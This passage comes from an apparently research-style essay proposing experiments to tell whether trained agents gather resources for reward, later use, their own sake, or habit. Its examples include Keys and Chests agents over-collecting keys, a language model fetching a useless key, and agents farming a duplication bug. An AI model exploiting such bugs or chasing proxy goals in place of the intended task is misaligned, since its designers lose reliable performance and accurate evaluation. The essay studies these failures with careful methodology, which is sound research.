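This experiment has two comparisons that the original Keys and Chests study lacks. A random agent shows how many shields an agent would pick up by accident, and the agents trained on longer episodes show how many a well-trained agent takes. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes collected shields at roughly the random rate, so they had probably stopped seeking them. The 25-step agent had a partial preference for shields, since it still ate some apples. A surplus test should therefore report how much the agent over-collects, not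 just whether it does.

### Useless questions and a useless key

An agent can also gather more information than it can use. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example conversations in which the computer worked out sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each sum had two unknown letters, so the computer had to ask the user for their values before answering. When the researchers then gave Gopher 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, even though its instructions were to answer once it had all the values.

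The useless-key experiment by Arghal and colleagues more closely resembles resource gathering. When the key was necessary, on average 98.6 percent of their language model's moves toward it were optimal, as were 99.2 percent of its moves to the door and then to the goal.

With the door removed, the model does not need even the first key. It sometimes took the key anyway, but still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs. Most of its mistaken moves were towards the key, which could suggest that the key strongly attracted it. This evidence would be more convincing if compared with the share of mistaken moves in that direction on the same grid without a key, because some would go that way anyway.

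The table compares the grid that has a useless key on one of two equally short routes with an otherwise identical grid without a key.

| Result | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Runs that picked up the key | 67.3% | – |

If the model would otherwise choose between the routes evenly, 67.3 percent is well above what chance would produce in about 100 runs. But the results don't include how often it took the same route when the key was absent, so it may have partly preferred the route itself. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's attraction to the key lowered its success rate, but the difference is only about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The model also didn't have to give up anything to collect the key on this grid, so its choice of route doesn't show that it would.

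To test the conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, one could give the key an invented name, explain that it opens doors, and run the same grids again. If the model still fetches the object when there is a door but ignores it when there is none, the word "key" probably caused the needless collecting. If it keeps collecting the object even without a door, the cause may be that the instructions mention the object.

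### A goal, a rule or a misread screen

Calling the surplus keys a "goal" of the agent doesn't establish what the network learned. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the agent has no internal representation of the goal or desire to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain their results, and consider it enough to show that a plausible objective exists.

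A much simpler policy would be to go to the nearest key, or to a chest if no keys are left. This rule works well when there are more chests than keys, but it makes the agent collect too many keys in the opposite case. Every maze is new, so the rule isn't a memorised route, but it doesn't involve comparing different numbers of keys.

Researchers could use a forked maze to tell whether an agent follows this rule or aims to hold as many keys as possible. One key lies a short way to the left, three lie further to the right, and a gate closes behind the agent whichever way it goes. An agent that aims to hold many keys should turn right, while one that follows the rule should turn left. Researchers would first have to check that the agent can reach the three keys when they are the only ones in the maze. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in CoinRun, with the wall that the agent could pass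 through, but they report none for keys.

The agent's attempts to reach its inventory suggest another explanation, that it mistook the key icons displayed there for keys it could collect. Its network had no memory, so it chose each move from the current image alone. Once it had taken every key in the maze, the icons were the only keys left in view. This had probably seldom happened in training, because there were always chests to open with its keys. Replacing the icons with a number would show whether they caused the behaviour.

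But misread icons can't explain the detours to real keys. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent receives the maze as separate grids of yes-or-no values. One grid marks the keys still in the maze and another marks the keys the agent holds, so the two are much harder to confuse. Agents given standard training still did badly when there were many keys.

A language model can also misread its surroundings. In grids without keys, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct in the reconstructed one. So some moves towards a useless key might be navigation errors by a model still trying to reach the goal square.

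For Keys and Chests, the simple rule seems the best explanation on present evidence. It explains the detours without assuming that the agent tracks how many keys it has, and it can also explain why the agent chases icons, if anything that looks like a key can trigger it. Both the rule and a fuller goal would count as gathering for its own sake, since either would lead the agent to collect keys that are neither rewarded nor useful. In other environments, an agent with the goal might find new and better ways to obtain keys, whereas an agent following the rule would only go to the next one it could see.

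### What it costs to treat a means as an end

Spare keys in a small maze waste little time. Marklund and colleagues show how the same kind of confusion can produce the worst possible result. They describe a faulty reward function as a mixture of the true reward and value:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here the value of a state is how much better the agent's expected future is from that state than on average, and β is the degree of confusion. The reward function is correct at β = 0, and at β = 1 it rewards a promising position as though it were a success.

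In their three-state world, the agent has to pass through a penalised intermediate state to get from the common state to the goal, and even a small β can make it wait there instead. With the earlier figures (100 points at the goal and 1,000 steps for a round trip), the best policy earns about 0.1 per step. The intermediate state is one step from the goal, so its value is about 99 points higher than that of the common state. A β of 0.011 therefore raises the faulty reward for waiting there, measured relative to the common state, from −1 to about 0.1 per step, which is as good as making the round trip. With any higher β, the best policy under the faulty reward is to wait in the intermediate state for ever.

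In this example, confusion of just over 1 percent is therefore enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

This mixture can arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of Keys and Chests would probably prefer the one that ends with the agent holding a key, because they expect the agent to open a chest next. A common training method assumes that people judge clips only by the rewards within them, so it would assign a reward to the key itself. An agent trained on that reward function would collect spare keys for the reward, which is bug farming through a loophole.

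The reward function in Keys and Chests was correct, but the network learned the wrong thing from it. The calculation still applies to a network that behaves as if keys had a small reward of their own. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the loss severe. The agent must be unable to visit high-reward states often, and it must be able to keep returning to a promising state with below-average reward.

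Ordinary keys don't meet the second condition, because the maze eventually runs out of them and the agent goes on to the last chest. The icons in the inventory come closer to meeting it. They never ran out because the agent could never collect them, so it could spend the rest of the episode trying while the chests stayed locked.

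## Combining the tests in one experiment

The Keys and Chests results left open whether the agent had a goal or followed a simple rule. Every other test also leaves some explanations unseparated. Before combining the tests, a researcher needs to know where two explanations predict the same behaviour and which tests have to come first.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose one seam in the mine has a duplication bug, and the agent also knows how to use a second, ordinary seam. The researcher can patch the bug, make ore useless, or start the agent with enough ore to win. Each change is tested with the agent frozen and again with long retraining. An asterisk marks a prediction that another explanation in the same row shares.

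| Change | Weights | Gathering pays at once | Useful later | End in itself | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug patched | Frozen | Turns to the second seam if ore paid there too* | Turns to the second seam* | Turns to the second seam* | Digs at the old seam |
| Bug patched | Retrained | Does what now earns most* | Does what now earns most* | Does what now earns most* | Does what now earns most* |
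| Ore useless, bug open | Frozen | Keeps gathering* | Stops | Keeps gathering* | Keeps gathering* |
| Ore useless, bug open | Retrained | Keeps gathering | Stops* | Stops in time* | Stops in time* |
| Ore supplied, bug open | Frozen | Keeps gathering* | Spends at once | Keeps gathering* | Digs as often as usual, then spends |
| Ore supplied, bug open | Retrained | Keeps gathering | Spends at once* | Spends at once in time* | Spends at once in time* |

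Three of these rows can, in principle, separate all four explanations. When ore becomes useless to frozen agents, only the one that gathered it for later use should stop. If training then continues with the bug unpatched, only the agent that earns points for ore should keep gathering. The frozen patch test separates the remaining two, an agent that wants ore and an agent with a digging habit, because only the first looks for another seam.

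An agent whose weights are frozen usually can't observe that ore has stopped earning points. While frozen, an agent that gathers ore for the points therefore behaves much like one that gathers it for its own sake, and the difference appears only when training resumes.

The second row is useless by itself if retraining lasts long enough. The "in time" entries are also uncertain, since a tendency that reduces reward only slightly, such as a short detour for a spare key, may persist through a lot of training.

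### The mining game under each test

The small mining game shows how much the order matters. In this game, a win requires 3 ore and is worth 12, and γ is 0.9. The "winner" is an agent rewarded only for winning, while the "farmer" also earns 1 point per ore. The flag in the table is a new goal that replaces the vault and is also worth 12 but needs no ore. Each entry gives the best policy in that version of the game and its discounted value.

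| Version of the game | Winner | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Bug open, vault | Duplicates twice, pays and wins (9.72) | Duplicates for ever (20) |
| Bug open, flag | Takes the flag (12) | Duplicates for ever (20) |
| Bug open, vault, starts with 3 ore | Pays at once (12) | Duplicates for ever (20) |
| Bug patched, vault | Mines three ore and wins (8.75) | Mines three ore and wins (11.46) |
| Bug patched, flag | Takes the flag (12) | Takes the flag (12) |
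| Bug patched, vault, starts with 3 ore | Pays at once (12) | Pays at once (12) |

Every test separates the two agents while the bug is open, but none does after the patch and retraining. A retrained farmer with 3 ore gets 12 by paying immediately and 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 by mining once more first, so it pays. For the same reason, it goes straight to the flag when ore has no use. A researcher who patched the bug before running the other tests would see both agents spend their ore promptly and ignore it when it has no use, and would probably conclude that both had always gathered it as a means.

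Researchers should therefore run the spending and goal-change tests before the patch, to find out why the agent was gathering resources, and again afterwards, to find out what it learns from the repaired game.

If someone has already patched the game and kept no copy of the old network, lowering the prize can make the farmer and the winner behave differently again. The farmer prefers paying to mining once more only if the prize W is greater than 1 + 0.9W, or W > 10. With a prize of 9, the retrained farmer mines forever and the winner still wins. This shows that the reward for ore is large enough to affect behavior, but it doesn't show what the lost network had learned.

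Testing a frozen copy of the agent works much better. Suppose each attempt to duplicate now yields only 1 ore. A frozen winner that responds to its ore count digs three times and then pays, but a frozen farmer keeps digging.

The share of ore spent can also be misleading, because the winner plays perfectly and still spends only 75 percent. The bug produces two ore at a time, so duplicating twice gives the winner 4 ore, of which it spends 3. Researchers should compare an agent's unspent stock with what the best policy would leave over, which isn't always zero.

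### Weighing two results

Most results will make an explanation more or less likely without ruling it out. Bayes' rule combines these results by multiplying the probability of each explanation by the probability of the observed result if that explanation is true, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the example below, all the likelihoods are invented and the four explanations start out equally probable. A frozen agent first turns to the second seam after the patch. In a separate test with the bug unpatched, it stops gathering when ore becomes useless.

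| Explanation | Chance of redirecting | Probability after redirection | Chance of stopping | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Useful later | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| End in itself | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Fixed habit | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The 0.5 in the first row reflects doubt about whether the second seam had also given points in training. Redirection almost rules out habit but leaves "useful later" and "end in itself" equally probable. The second result favors "useful later" and would have raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.73 even without the first, so a researcher with time for only one of these tests should choose the second.

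The answer depends on the likelihoods, and the most doubtful are the three 0.1 probabilities of stopping. These may be too low, because a frozen agent may also stop gathering if the change confuses it. If each were 0.4, the final probability of "useful later" would be 0.54 instead of 0.83. A sham change that leaves ore useful would show whether confusion alone makes the agent stop.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true and that, given that explanation, the two results are independent. The first assumption is false if an agent gathers ore for both points and tools. The second is false if the agent plays badly whenever anything changes, because that affects both results.

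### A protocol

A real study could run as follows:

1. Build a small game with a planted bug, meaning one that the researchers added on purpose and can switch off.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts in each test, and what result would count against it.
3. Train control agents to fit each of the four explanations, along with the agents under study. Use many training runs for each kind and save every network.
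4. With the bug still open, test frozen copies by supplying ore and by making it useless. Then retrain separate copies under the same changes.
5. Patch the bug for one set of frozen copies and make a sham patch for another.
6. Retrain the patched copies, counting the ore they gather throughout, and repeat the tests from step 4.

Each test should start from a fresh copy of the saved network, because retraining a copy for one test could change its results on the next.

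A planted bug is easier to study than one that agents happen to find, because the researchers know whether it gives reward directly, can record the first time an agent uses it, and can close it without changing anything else. TOYBOX, a set of editable Atari remakes, would be a suitable place to plant one. Foley and colleagues, who built it, considered it nearly impossible to match the originals bug for bug, so a researcher who wants a particular bug has to add it anyway. However, planted bugs will probably be simpler than natural ones such as the Q*bert glitch, which a test designer would be unlikely to think of.

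### Control agents

Researchers can use control agents to check whether the tests recognize each kind of gathering. The first two kinds are fairly easy to produce. To produce gathering that is rewarded immediately, the researchers reward the agent for each ore it collects. To produce gathering that is useful later, they reward only winning, and vary both the starting stock and how much ore the goal requires, so that the agent has a reason to consider both.

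Keys and Chests suggests a way to produce the third kind, which is to train the agent where there is always more use for ore than there is ore, so that gathering all of it is never a disadvantage. To produce a habit, the researchers could train the agent in a single mine with a fixed start, since Langosco and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents tend to memorize simple action sequences when the training levels lack variety.

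The labels on these last two are less certain, because training may not teach the networks what was intended. Simple hand-written programs would be useful additional controls. A script that digs ten times and then walks to the vault certainly has a fixed habit, although it may not resemble a network with one.

Researchers can also use the control agents to replace the invented likelihoods with measured ones. If 40 of 50 agents trained to need ore turn to the second seam, the estimated chance of redirection is 0.8, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.67 to 0.89. Researchers could estimate the likelihoods from half of the control agents and then check whether the calculation classifies the other half correctly. The person running the tests would preferably not know which agent is which. If the calculation can't sort the control agents, there is little point in using it on an agent whose kind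 is unknown.

Controls matter because the obvious explanation can be wrong even when the effect is large. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find a red ball in a grid world where they could see only the area in front of them. A network with memory beat a smaller one without memory by 25 percentage points and was ahead in 29 of 30 pairs of runs. Memory could have helped by storing what the agent had seen, which is the obvious explanation, or by letting the network count steps, since episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time.

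To separate these possibilities, Reveron-Fonseca trained agents that each differed in one respect and tested them on 64 new maps:

| Agent | Success on new maps |
|---|---|
| With memory | 95.0% |
| Same size, no memory, told the step number | 91.7% |
| Same size, no memory, not told the step number | 65.1% |
| With memory, but erased at every step | 67.0% |

Most of the apparent advantage of memory came from knowing the time. Researchers could make the same mistake in a gathering study if an agent stops digging because the episode is nearly over rather than because ore has become useless. Making ore useless at different points in the episode would help separate the two explanations.

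### Fixing the predictions first

Researchers running a gathering study could get a result they like in many ways. They could choose whether to count ore per step or per episode, leave out agents that got stuck, or decide after seeing the data that a detour of five steps doesn't count as a detour. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) list forming a hypothesis after seeing the results among the field's common errors.

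The usual remedy is preregistration. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a guide for language-processing researchers, describes how they can record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a time-stamping website before starting a study. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) acknowledges a debate over whether this suits computational research, where people often develop a method by trying things out. The objection seems weaker for these tests because the explanations and most of their predictions exist before anyone trains an agent. Researchers can still explore first if they use different training runs for the final test.

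Software can enforce the plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command to start a run did not work if the protocol differed from the committed version. When one part of the experiment repeatedly failed, the researchers recorded it as missing under a rule they had set before the last attempt. Reveron-Fonseca kept the 64 new maps sealed until the analysis was settled, and the software blocked reopening them for a different analysis.

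The plan should specify how large an effect has to be, as well as its direction. Reveron-Fonseca had decided that memory would count as the explanation only if it gave an advantage of at least 15 points over the agent that knew the time. The actual difference was 3.3 points, which was statistically significant, so without the threshold someone could have reported it as evidence that memory mattered. After seeing earlier results, Reveron-Fonseca also added some of the most informative agents, including the one without memory or the step number, and labelled those comparisons exploratory. A gathering study should also label as exploratory any test the researchers think of partway through.

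### How many training runs

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights. Two agents with the same reward and different seeds can behave quite differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained ten agents that differed only in their seeds, split them into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

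Seeds can also affect how agents gather. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that, in some runs of ForageWorld, agents preferred food patches where they were less certain of their own position. Foley and colleagues tested only one Breakout agent for each length of training, so either training length or chance could explain why the two aimed at different places. Running 30 trials in each condition doesn't resolve this, because the trials only describe the same two networks more precisely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that, in language-model training, repeated tests of one trained policy are not independent repetitions of the training.

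Published work often uses too few seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs were common, but a reliable median score on one set of 26 Atari games required about 50 to 100. Confidence intervals calculated from 3 runs were too narrow. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, needed 10 to 100 or more seeds per algorithm and game for trustworthy intervals, depending on how they weighted the games. Both studies compared algorithms across many games, so their numbers don't transfer directly to a study of one mine. Jordan and colleagues recommend small controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, partly because researchers can find a worthwhile one for any budget.

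The required number depends on how much the runs vary and how small a difference matters. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain the calculation for reinforcement learning. For two groups with the same standard deviation σ and a true difference Δ, the standard formula is

seeds per group ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

For a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the required sample as 16 seeds per group to detect a 5-point difference and about 99 to detect a 2-point difference. These sample sizes give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

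The two tests in the likelihood example would need very different numbers of seeds. If 80 percent of one kind of agent stop gathering and 10 percent of another do, about ten seeds of each are enough to tell them apart. Redirection, where the chances were 80 and 50 percent, takes about 40 of each. Redirection could not separate "useful later" from "end in itself" with any number of seeds if the true rate is 80 percent for both.

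Researchers can make better use of their seeds by making the patched and sham-patched copies from the same saved network and having them play the same mines. This pairing removes much of the variation between networks from the comparison. Patterson and colleagues recommend controlling shared sources of randomness in this way.

Averages can still hide important results. Patterson and colleagues describe a case in which about 5 percent of runs with a standard training method ended very badly. Ten runs would miss all such failures about 60 percent of the time. Some researchers average only the middle half of their runs to reduce the influence of outliers, but if one agent in twenty hoards ore, that average would leave out a finding. Patterson and colleagues also warn against discarding runs that crash or produce absurd scores. They mention that the agent may have learned so well that it broke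 the game, which would make the run one of the most interesting in a study of exploits.

It is therefore better to report every agent's ore count and the share of agents that behaved in each way, with an interval for each share. With 50 seeds, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 92.9 to 100 percent when every agent shows a behaviour, and 0 to 7.1 percent when none does. With 5 seeds, the same method gives 57 to 100 percent when all five show it. Even if no control agent redirected, a likelihood of exactly zero would not be justified, because it would rule out the corresponding explanation whatever the later test results.

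Sorting agents into "gathers" and "does not gather" can add noise. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was 76 percent evaluation noise, and replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of 30 agents. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 pairs of seeds with this verdict, but 11 with the success rate. Evaluating each network three more times would cut the number of pairs needed for the verdict to 46. Researchers studying gathering should count ore instead of sorting agents where they can, and replay each frozen agent several times before putting it in a category.

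More seeds also don't make up for too few mines. Reveron-Fonseca needed 21 pairs of seeds to estimate the gap between the two original networks to within 5 points on a fixed set of 64 maps. Estimating the gap that precisely for maps in general required 178 pairs, and adding maps would have been more effective than adding seeds.

All of this favours small games. Langosco and colleagues report that each training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so 50 seeds of each of the four control agents would take about 6,000 hours before anyone trained the agents under study. Reveron-Fonseca completed 188 runs in about 30 hours on a laptop. Patterson and colleagues compare a researcher who can't do enough runs to an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat. They say the laboratory should do a different experiment rather than the same one with one rat. They also advise starting with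 an environment simple enough for the researcher to be confident of the outcome. The small mining game is simple enough because anyone can calculate what the winner and the farmer should do at every step.
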